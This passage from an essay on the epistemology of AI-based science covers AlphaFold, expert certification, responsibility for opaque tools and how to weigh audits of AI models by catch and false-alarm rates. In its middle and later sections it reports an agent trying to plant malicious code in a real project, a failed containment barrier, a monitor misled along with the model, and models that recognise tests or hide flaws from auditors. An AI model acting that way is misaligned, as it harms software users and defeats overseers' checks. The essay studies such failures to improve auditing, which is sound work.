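Kevin Buzzard, who had a grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, faces the same gap. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the grant also commits him to building a document where people can explore the modern proof, and that he doubts Anthropic will do that part. The kernel also doesn't check who deserves credit. The AI Architect, a newsletter, reports that the mathematician Steven Miller read an AI-generated proof about packing spheres and complained that it reused an argument from his 2016 paper without citing it.

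### Predictions that outrun experiments

Most AI outputs don't come with a proof. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Laboratories can test a prediction by determining the shape experimentally, but this is slow, expensive and sometimes impossible. In 2020 the main public database had about 170,000 protein structures, most of them from experiments. By 2024 AlphaFold had predicted over 200 million, more than a thousand times as many.

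Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, points out that most scientists use these predictions without testing them. In drug discovery, for example, another program may design molecules to fit a predicted structure, and the first laboratory test is of the molecules. Zakharova asks whether the untested predictions are scientific knowledge, and argues that three plausible claims can't all be true:

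1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge.
3. Scientific knowledge can't be strongly opaque, meaning that no human knows it or has any way to get at it.

Nobody has discovered a general principle of protein folding. If AlphaFold has learned one, it is somewhere in the network, where no one can read it. The third claim implies that this principle isn't scientific knowledge. The second then implies that the predictions that depend on it aren't either, which contradicts the first.

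A reliabilist would drop the second claim, since AlphaFold's predictions are usually accurate. Zakharova defends it by comparing the predictions to lottery tickets. Even if you know that your ticket has a one in a million chance of winning, you don't know that it will lose. Likewise, a good success rate doesn't give anyone knowledge of a particular structure. Zakharova also imagines a "science guru" with a good record of predicting Nobel-worthy discoveries, whose next prediction we wouldn't call scientific knowledge. By contrast, astronomers know that Halley's comet will return in 2061, because they know the laws that govern its orbit.

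Zakharova rejects the third claim instead, using the philosopher Alexander Bird's account of science as a collective enterprise that can know things no individual knows. On this account, scientific knowledge must be something that can be stated as a claim, be subject to procedures that tend to filter out falsehoods, and feed into further research or decisions. Zakharova argues that AlphaFold's predictions and its hidden principle both meet these conditions, so science can know how proteins fold even though no scientist does.

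This works better for the predictions than for the principle. Researchers have compared many predictions with experiments, but nobody has been able to examine the principle separately, or even establish that there is one. Zakharova admits that AlphaFold might be using shortcuts that don't reflect how proteins fold. In *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024) argue that the best explanation of such successful predictions is that the system represents the world accurately. The pneumonia network shows that there can be other explanations, although a shortcut that works for a huge variety of proteins is harder to imagine than one that works in two hospitals.

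A less radical solution is to weaken the second claim, so that a prediction could also count as knowledge if it came from enough data through methods that filter out errors. Zakharova objects that this tells us only that AlphaFold is reliable, which we already knew. But that may be all a biologist needs when she decides whether to use a structure. Song, in *Examining the Reliability of AI Predictive Knowledge*, traces AlphaFold's reliability to the way scientists combine its predictions with other scientific products. If a structure is badly wrong, molecules designed to fit it will probably fail in the laboratory. That check comes too late to save the drug company's money, but it can still be good enough because it comes before any patient takes the drug.

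### Experts as checkers

For many outputs, the best available check is the judgement of someone who knows the subject. Afroogh and colleagues make this the basis of "Interactive AI", their plan to have experts certify AI outputs for everyone else. The plan includes standard tests for each field, panels of expert reviewers, records of how accurate a system's predictions were, and networks of qualified people who could challenge the system's outputs.

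The proposal includes both certifying a system and verifying each of its outputs, which are different tasks. If experts test and certify a system, lay people get evidence about its reliability, but this raises the problem of which cases the tests should cover. Afroogh and colleagues' comparison with patients who rely on pharmacists fits certification better, because a pharmacist can't tell by looking at a pill whether it will help a particular patient and relies on trial results.

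Verifying every output avoids that problem but can take as long as doing the work without AI. If a radiologist needs five minutes to check each X-ray, 1,000 X-rays will take her about 83 hours. The AI saves her time only if checking its answer is quicker than making the diagnosis herself. She may also miss its mistakes. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, advice from a biased model made even expert clinicians less accurate.

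Afroogh and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. Experts bring the biases of their disciplines, and on contentious subjects such as Covid-19 or climate change they may disagree because their values differ. Waiting for their approval could delay useful systems. Powerful interests could capture the professions that control certification, and people without access to certified experts could be disadvantaged. As a remedy, Afroogh and colleagues propose diverse, transparent panels in which the wider community can take part.

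*Who Checks the Fact Checkers* supports a remedy of this kind. It distinguishes experts' trust in each other from other people's trust in experts, which depends on intermediaries who pass the information on. It argues for many independent human intermediaries who can contest each other's claims. A patient would have more reason to trust a certificate for an AI system if rival certifiers could test the same system and publish their disagreements. Companies would have to give these certifiers access to the system.

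### Who answers for an opaque tool?

It makes sense to trust an expert who vouches for an AI system only if the expert is in a position to do so. In *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen (2023) argues that for many systems nobody is in that position. She starts from Hardwig's observation that scientists have to trust each other to be honest and careful, and adds that they also have to trust each other to make acceptable value judgements, such as how much evidence to require before announcing a result. Only someone who can answer for their actions can be trusted in this sense.

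Scientists also use instruments they don't understand, but Koskinen thinks this is acceptable because someone else understands the instrument and takes responsibility for it. We trust engineers in the same way when we cross a bridge. She argues that this kind of trust fails with an opaque AI system, because even its developers don't fully know how it reaches its results. In one of her examples, researchers designed a colourful sticker that made image classifiers label almost any scene containing it a toaster, and it wasn't entirely clear why it worked. That mistake is obvious, but a scientist might miss a subtler one.

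Koskinen accepts that Durán and Formanek describe well how scientists justify relying on such systems, but objects that their theory covers only reliance and not who is responsible. She also considers the reply that human minds are opaque too. Scientists may not know where their hypotheses came from, but they have to justify them publicly, with evidence that others can examine and that needn't resemble their original thinking. An AI system's output may have no such independent justification.

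This last point also limits her objection. A Lean proof is a justification that anyone can examine, so nobody has to answer for how the model produced it. Koskinen agrees that opacity is harmless when AI only suggests hypotheses and scientists justify them separately. Her objection applies when the output is itself the evidence, as when researchers sort a million images with a classifier and draw conclusions from the totals.

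Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that Koskinen sets too high a standard for responsibility, because she seems to require that the responsible person fully understand how the system works internally. Peters thinks it is enough that people can design, monitor and control the system so that it is reliable and follows accepted procedures. Parents don't understand the processes in a three-year-old's brain, yet they are responsible for the damage the child does. Researchers don't fully understand their own thinking either, so by Koskinen's standard nobody could take responsibility for any researcher's conclusions. Peters adds that this standard would let AI companies deny responsibility for a system by pointing out that it is opaque.

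The example of the child is weak. A parent may have to pay for a broken window, but that gives nobody a reason to believe what the child says about how it broke. Koskinen made a similar distinction in a 2024 response, saying that developers can be morally and legally responsible for a tool without being able to take informed responsibility for its results. She says a researcher must be able to explain on request the criteria behind individual classifications.

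The comparison with researchers is stronger, and Peters develops it in a second reply, *Living with Uncertainty* (Peters, 2024). A neuroradiologist might defend a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease by pointing to plaques on the scan, her training on thousands of patients and her excellent record. Other scientists would accept this, although nobody can tell whether the plaques actually led her to the diagnosis. Peters argues that developers can provide the same kinds of reasons for an AI system, with a post-hoc explanation in place of the radiologist's own. Trust could then come in degrees, and research that uses opaque AI would receive somewhat less of it.

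However, this reply relies on explanations as well as norms and institutions. Peters requires that a system be accurate, that experts help design and validate it, that developers monitor it, and that its explanations be "sufficiently faithful". To test faithfulness, he suggests checking whether LIME and SHAP agree and whether hiding the highlighted features makes the system less accurate. A suppressor variable, such as age in the loan model, can pass both checks. The checks might show which features the system uses, but not whether those features are good reasons for its answers.

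Peters is right that someone can vouch for a system without understanding all of it, as people vouch for colleagues. But they do need to know which mistakes the checks on it would catch. Scientists have had centuries to learn how people go wrong, and they developed peer review and replication in response. Peters concedes that the equivalent institutions for AI may not yet be as comprehensive or as powerful.

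### When checking is enough

Checking an output can replace knowledge of the system if there is a clear standard for a correct output, if applying it costs less than doing the task, and if the system can do harm only through the output that people check. Four tasks meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Task | Clear standard | Check cheaper than the task | Harm only through the output |
|---|---|---|---|
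| Proving a theorem in Lean | Yes, once people agree on the statement | Yes | Yes, if the AI can do nothing but write proofs |
| Predicting a protein's shape | Yes | No | Yes |
| Diagnosing pneumonia from an X-ray | Partly, since experts can disagree | Sometimes | Yes |
| Repairing software with internet access | Partly, since tests miss some faults | Often | No |

When checking an output takes too much effort, people skip it and rely on the system's track record, as biologists do with most of AlphaFold's structures. An explanation can sometimes make checking easier, as the highlighted paths did in large mazes.

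Agents, which are AI systems that take actions in the world, often fail the last condition. Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project while working on a cybersecurity exercise. A correct solution to the exercise would have revealed nothing about the attack, which would already have happened by the time anyone marked the solution.

Someone could instead check every action as an output before it takes effect, but each action would then need a clear standard and an easy check. The same command may be harmless in a simulation and a crime on a real company's server, and a short list of rules like the kernel's can't distinguish the two cases. Checking actions one by one can also miss harm that comes from their combination. Afroogh and colleagues warn of this for systems in which several language models pass work to each other and choose their own tools. They recommend keeping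 tamper-resistant records of everything such a system does and having other software enforce rules while the system runs.

Developers can also restore the last condition by cutting the system off from everything except the channel they check. They then have to trust the barrier instead of the model. In the incidents Anthropic assessed in September 2026, the barrier had failed. A model writing proofs behind the same faulty barrier could attack a real company and still produce a valid proof that the kernel would accept.

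## What an AI epistemology would have to supply

When people can't check an AI system's outputs one by one, they have to rely on evidence about the system itself. Researchers have plenty of such evidence, from test scores to circuits, but no agreed way to decide how much is enough. Afroogh and colleagues want a field of AI epistemology to provide one.

### The proposal

Afroogh and colleagues think AI researchers have used performance scores as a substitute for criteria of knowledge. They set the new field three questions:

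1. What kind of evidence do AI systems produce, and how can people test it against the world and not just against more data like the training data?
2. How can scientists test hypotheses made by AI as critically as they test their own?
3. What part should scientific communities play in verifying knowledge that comes from AI, and how can they audit it without assuming that all good reasoning resembles human reasoning?

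The proposal would also draw a firm line between genuine scientific discoveries and by-products of computation, and enforce it with new forms of peer review, replication and falsification. In the diabetes study, the idea that fat cells lie closer to hormone-producing cells in people with the disease could have been either, until the researchers measured the tissue. But that was an ordinary measurement, and the proposal includes no example where ordinary methods would fail to tell the two apart.

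The six-paragraph proposal names these tasks but doesn't carry any of them out, so it gives a hospital no test or threshold to apply. Afroogh and colleagues say that research on causes and mechanisms is promising but not enough even to begin an AI epistemology. They admit that the field could become "excessively abstract and philosophical", and that computer scientists, statisticians and philosophers may not agree on what valid knowledge is. They propose balancing rigour with practicality, but this remedy is also rather abstract.

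### Work under similar names

In *Can Generative AI Produce Novel Evidence?*, Khosrowi and Finn address a question close to the first one. Archaeologists have begun using generative AI to reconstruct destroyed artefacts, and it is unclear whether a reconstruction is evidence of what the artefact looked like or only a hypothesis that needs evidence. Khosrowi and Finn argue that it can at least be higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about what the other evidence supports, and that it may sometimes be new evidence in its own right.

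The largest collection, Durán and Pozzi's *Philosophy of Science for Machine Learning* (2026), runs to more than 500 pages and includes chapters on neuroscience, climate science and public health. Its publisher describes the existing debate as "fragmented". Durán's chapter on computational reliabilism comes closest to a standard of evidence because it gives indicators to look for, but he hasn't said how to weigh them.

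Mattioli and colleagues examine what the inventors of XAI methods assumed an explanation to be. They compare four gradient-based heatmap methods and find that the inventors justified them in different ways. The plain gradient follows directly from the model's mathematics. The inventors of Grad-CAM tested whether its heatmaps located the right object, while the inventors of layer-wise relevance propagation mostly showed that its heatmaps looked sensible. The fourth method, integrated gradients, explains an input only by comparing it with a reference input.

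Mattioli and colleagues assign the four methods to philosophical schools, from "logical positivist" to "postmodernist". The labels fit loosely, and they accept that a method can fall between schools. Their practical advice is better. They say a medical researcher who believes there is a fact about how the model works shouldn't choose a method whose inventors justified it by how its output looks. Adebayo's tests on damaged networks showed how badly such a choice can go wrong. But Mattioli and colleagues deliberately don't assess whether any of the methods is correct.

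Williams and colleagues describe cases in which philosophy led to better experiments. In one, researchers trained probes to tell from a language model's activations whether a statement was true, and took the probes to reveal the model's beliefs. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that the probes often failed on new kinds of statement, and objected that an internal state isn't a belief unless the model uses it. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then built better datasets and altered the activations to see whether the model's outputs changed. An AI epistemology would need many more exchanges like this, in which researchers turn a philosophical distinction into a test that some results fail.

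The name "AI epistemology" also refers to other work. UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026) included a talk by John Greco on how people might come to know things from generative AI, which is closer to the old question of when to believe what others tell us.

### Is a new field necessary?

A sceptic could say that nobody needs a new field, since Levinstein, Herrmann, Marks and Tegmark managed without one. Statistics already provides the bound on failures after a clean run of tests, and the comparison with random networks. Measurement theory, which psychologists and educators developed to work out what their tests measure, covers much of the rest. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* applies it to AI with three questions: what is someone claiming, what did they test, and what evidence is there that the test supports the claim? OpenAI, for example, described GPT-4 as showing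 "human-level performance" on graduate exams. The results are evidence that the model can answer exam questions, but concluding that it can do a graduate's job would require further evidence.

Philosophers had a similar argument about computer simulations in 2009. In *The Philosophy of Simulation*, Frigg and Reiss answered colleagues who thought that simulations required a new philosophy of science. They concluded that simulations "raise few if any new philosophical problems", because doubts about a simulation divide into two familiar questions. The first is a mathematical question about whether the computer has solved the equations accurately enough, and the second is whether the equations describe the world well enough, which people ask about any scientific model. One of their examples is a pendulum. If its arm is rigid, a person can solve the equations on paper. If the arm has a freely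 swinging hinge, only a computer can approximate the solution, but the symbols for angle and momentum still mean the same thing.

Humphreys replied that computational methods change the position of people. They "push humans away from the centre of the epistemological enterprise", because nobody can follow the calculation, and people now have to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities. He defined epistemic opacity in this reply. He also thought philosophers should ask what people can know in practice, with the time and computers they have, and not only what they could know in principle. *Why are human epistemic agents not displaced in machine learning scientific inquiries?* (2026), a chapter in Durán and Pozzi's book, disputes the idea that machines are displacing people. It examines how scientists design and use machine learning, as well as its outputs.

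Frigg and Reiss concede that scientists usually check a simulation by comparing its results with known data, which tests the equations and the calculation together. When the results are wrong, scientists can't tell whether the error is in the equations or the calculation. Even correct results are a poor guide to cases beyond the data, because two errors may be cancelling out. The problem is worse for the pneumonia network, because nobody wrote down equations for pneumonia that could be checked separately, so any check of the network depends entirely on comparing its results with data.

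According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013, revised February 2026), philosophers and practitioners now accept that simulations are opaque, but Frigg and Reiss's neat division has held up less well because modellers sometimes choose equations partly to cancel out errors in the calculation. The entry grants that the question of whether simulations were philosophically new can look like a distraction, but says that it involves distinctions too important to dismiss.

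Some of the most useful work on simulation came from Wendy Parker, who argued that a simulation supports a hypothesis only if it would probably have given a different result had the hypothesis been false. She borrowed this idea of a "severe test" from Deborah Mayo's work on experiments, and asked for a list of the common errors in simulations and ways to check for each.

John Symons and Jack Horner doubt that conventional statistics can be applied to software at all. A program with 27 independent yes-or-no branches has over 100 million possible paths, and testing one path may reveal nothing about the next. Their doubt goes too far, because a random sample of real uses is a fair guide to the failure rate in those uses, however complicated the program is. But they are right that the sample provides little information about uses unlike the ones sampled.

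The sceptic is therefore mostly right that the ideas already exist. Even a model that recognises tests has a precedent, since psychologists have long had to deal with people who guess the purpose of an experiment. But the existing disciplines haven't supplied agreement on how to apply those ideas to AI, or measurements of how well methods for studying AI work. Statisticians knew how to run a randomised trial well before 1962, when American law required drug companies to show that their drugs worked. AI researchers need something like that requirement more than they need a new branch of philosophy, and it would have to cover at least five things.

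### A claim, its scope and a standard of evidence

Before testing a system, the people responsible for it would have to state what they claim and which cases the claim covers. For example, they might claim that over the next year, at a given threshold, a network will flag at least 90% of the pneumonia cases among adults at a particular hospital. That claim could turn out to be false, whereas "the network detects pneumonia" is too vague to test. Fixing the scope in advance also stops anyone from leaving out failures afterwards.

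They would also need a standard of evidence for each kind of claim, since a result that supports one may be worthless for another:

| Claim about | Evidence that could support it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| An output | A check of this answer, or the share of similar answers that proved correct | A high overall score |
| Reliability | Results on a fresh sample from the stated range, with a margin of error | Results from wherever data was easy to get |
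| Mechanism | Interventions with results that rival explanations and random networks can't match | A heatmap that looks sensible |
| New conditions | Knowledge of what the behaviour depends on, with checks during use | A long clean record in the old conditions |

A usable standard would put numbers in the middle column, and those numbers should depend on the stakes. Choosing them is partly a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, which epistemology cannot settle.

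### How much a clean audit is worth

Nobody can weigh the evidence in that table without knowing how often the methods behind it go wrong. Courts already ask about error rates in forensic science. Durán notes that one criterion in the American federal standard for expert testimony is whether a method's error rates are known.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain serious flaw. An audit catches the flaw 60% of the time when it is there, and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when it isn't. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the model has the flaw is

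(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.045,

or about 4.5%. The top line is the chance that the flaw is there and the audit misses it. The bottom line adds the chance that there is no flaw and no false alarm.

A second clean audit lowers the figure to about 1.9% if it is independent of the first, meaning that the second team finds the flaws the first team missed as easily as any others. If the second audit repeats the first, with the same questions and tools, it will miss whatever the first missed, and the figure stays at 4.5%. Most pairs of audits probably fall in between. If the second team would catch only 30% of the flaws the first team missed, the figure falls to about 3.3%.

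The results also depend heavily on the catch rate. With the same 10% starting point and 5% false alarms, the chance of a flaw would be:

| Catch rate | After one clean audit | After two independent clean audits | After one alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.6% | 5.7% | 40% |
| 60% | 4.5% | 1.9% | 57% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 67% |

If an audit catches 60% of flaws, finding nothing roughly halves the chance that a model has a flaw, whereas reporting one makes that chance almost six times as high. This supports Google DeepMind's view that its methods are better at showing that a model is flawed than at showing that it isn't.

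The 10% is a guess, and people will disagree about it. Someone who started at 50% would still be at about 30% after one clean audit. Auditors don't have to resolve that disagreement if they report their catch rate and false-alarm rate, because readers can then start from their own estimate and work out how far the audit should move them.

### Where the 60% could come from

The catch rate is harder to report because nobody has measured it. Auditors could measure it by planting flaws in models and counting how many they find. To estimate a rate of 60% to within ten percentage points, they would need about 90 models, each with a different flaw. The planted-flaw study AuditBench covered only 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, and planted flaws may be easier to find than accidental ones.

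Measuring the false-alarm rate is another difficulty, because it requires models known to be free of flaws. Researchers can train a model without planting a flaw in it, but if an auditor then reports one, it may be a real flaw that nobody intended.

Developers could also look at flaws discovered after an audit. For example, the recklessness of Mythos 5 counts as a miss for Anthropic's pre-release audits. But a list of known misses doesn't give the miss rate, because nobody knows how many flaws are still undiscovered.

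Biologists get around this problem when they estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and count how many of the next catch have marks. Two teams of auditors could do something similar with one model. Suppose the first team finds 12 flaws, the second finds 10, and 6 are the same. The first team found 6 of the second team's 10, which suggests that it finds about 60% of all flaws. If its 12 flaws are 60% of the total, the model has about 20, of which the two teams have found 16 between them.

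This method works on real flaws and doesn't require flawless models, but it assumes that the teams work independently and that all flaws are about equally easy to find. If some flaws are invisible to both teams, the overlap will make their catch rate look better than it is. The worst case would be a model that deliberately hid a flaw, since both teams would probably miss it. Until better measurements exist, auditors could give a range. If they thought their catch rate was between 30% and 90%, one clean audit would lower the 10% to between 1.2% and 7.6%.

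### Combining different kinds of evidence

Developers often have three kinds of evidence about a language model: its behaviour, its internal activity and its own account of itself. These are not independent checks, because the same training shaped all three, and they can fail together. In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, the same reasoning misled both Mythos 5 and its monitor.

Evidence about mechanisms also often depends on behaviour. Williams and colleagues point out that researchers can use odd mistakes in unusual cases to identify what needs explaining and narrow down the possible mechanisms. This is a good way to do research, but a behavioural test that suggested an explanation can't also count as separate support for it, so the explanation has to pass a new test.

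A reasonable way to weigh each piece of evidence is to ask, as Parker does about simulations, how likely the result would be if the claim were false. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model behaves differently in tests. If 90% of models that behave differently would deny it, and 95% of models that don't would also deny it, a denial lowers that chance only to about 9.5%. An admission would raise it to about 18%.

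*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026), which discusses whether to believe what AI systems say about their inner states, describes a "credibility trap". If training shapes what a system says about itself, its statements may be products of that training and not genuine reports. But the paper also objects to dismissing whatever AI systems say about themselves while treating them as sources on everything else, because that decides the question before anyone examines the evidence. Both points favour measuring how informative self-reports are. Williams and colleagues describe a method that Felix Binder and colleagues used to do this. They compared how well a model predicts its own behaviour with how well a second model predicts it after training on the first model's outputs. If the first model does no better, its self-reports add nothing beyond what an outsider could learn from the same records.

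Researchers also need a rule for weighing conflicting evidence, which Durán's reliability indicators don't provide. A sensible rule would be that a specific, repeatable sign of a fault outweighs a generally good record until someone has explained the sign. This follows from the table of audits, where an alarm changed the probability much more than a clean result did.

### Who has to hold the justification

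Few doctors could assess any of this evidence. Afroogh and colleagues propose that doctors rely on verification by experts, an arrangement they call a "reliance-trust chain". The experts then need good evidence, and philosophers disagree about how much of it experts can take from the people who built the tool.

Tyler Burge argued that we are entitled to rely on our senses and on what other people tell us without first proving them reliable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anouk Barberousse and Marion Vorms extended this to computer simulations, which they think we can be entitled to rely on because of the experts and mathematics behind them. John Symons and Ramón Alvarado disagree, pointing out that we trust someone's calculations because she has shown that she can calculate, not because mathematics is reliable. The pneumonia network supports their objection, since competent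 researchers built it with standard methods and it still did much worse in Indiana.

*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that chatbots increasingly meet the reliabilist standard for knowledge but not the internalist one, and that people can pass knowledge on properly only if they have reasons for it. A reliabilist can reject this and still want someone to know the reasons, because when a system starts to fail, someone has to know what the original evidence covered to decide which uses should stop.

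A workable rule would divide responsibility for justifying trust between the user and an identifiable person or institution. That person or institution would hold the evidence about the system and let outsiders challenge it. The user would need a good reason to trust them and would need to know which cases the evidence covers. This rule is closer to Peters's position than to Koskinen's in their dispute over who can answer for an opaque tool, because it doesn't require anyone to understand the whole system. But it does require someone to know which errors the checks would catch, and at present often nobody does.

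The rule should be stricter when the output is the only evidence. Durán gives the example of face recognition in criminal cases. When there is also DNA evidence, a mistaken match is likely to be discovered. Without it, the match may decide the case, and the expert who presents it in court should be able to give the error rate for photographs like the one used.

### The requirements applied to the X-ray network

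Suppose a hospital in Indiana is considering the pneumonia network. The AUC of 0.931 is of little use because it was measured on patients at two other hospitals and doesn't specify a threshold. The hospital could instead ask for evidence that the network will catch at least 90% of pneumonia cases among its own patients. The Indiana test set contained 39 cases. Even if the network had caught 37 of them, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 99%. The hospital would need roughly 100 more cases to be confident of 90%, and since only about one X-ray in a hundred there showed pneumonia, someone would have to read about 10,000 X-rays to find them.

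Trusting a single flag requires different evidence. Few of the network's flags in Indiana were correct, so a flag is a reason to look at the X-ray again, but not to believe that the patient has pneumonia.

The developers can test whether the network uses the metal token by painting it out and running the images again. If the scores stay the same, they can conclude that the network doesn't use the token, but it might still use the hospital, because most other parts of the image also reveal where it came from. A heatmap with nothing highlighted in the corner wouldn't add much, since it could miss the same clues.

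This network is small enough for someone to measure an audit's error rates properly. Zech and colleagues' training sets already provide a way to plant the flaw, because identifying the hospital helped a network predict pneumonia only when pneumonia rates differed between hospitals. A developer could train 100 networks on data with unequal rates and 100 on data with equal rates, shuffle them, and ask auditors with heatmaps to pick out the ones that rely on the hospital. The shares they picked from the first and second groups would be good estimates of the audit's catch rate and false-alarm rate, though only for this flaw. Nobody could afford to train a leading language model 200 times for the same test.

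The hospital would also have to decide in advance which changes would suspend its claims until it retested the network. These should include a new scanner, a different style of token and a rise in pneumonia cases. The hospital should check the threshold separately, since that was what failed when Chapagai and colleagues moved their edema network to a new hospital.

The radiology department or an outside certifier could keep the test results and answer questions about them. The doctor who sees the flags doesn't need to have read the results, but she needs to know that about one flag in 77 is correct, and that if the hospital bought a new scanner last week, nobody has yet tested the network on images from that scanner.
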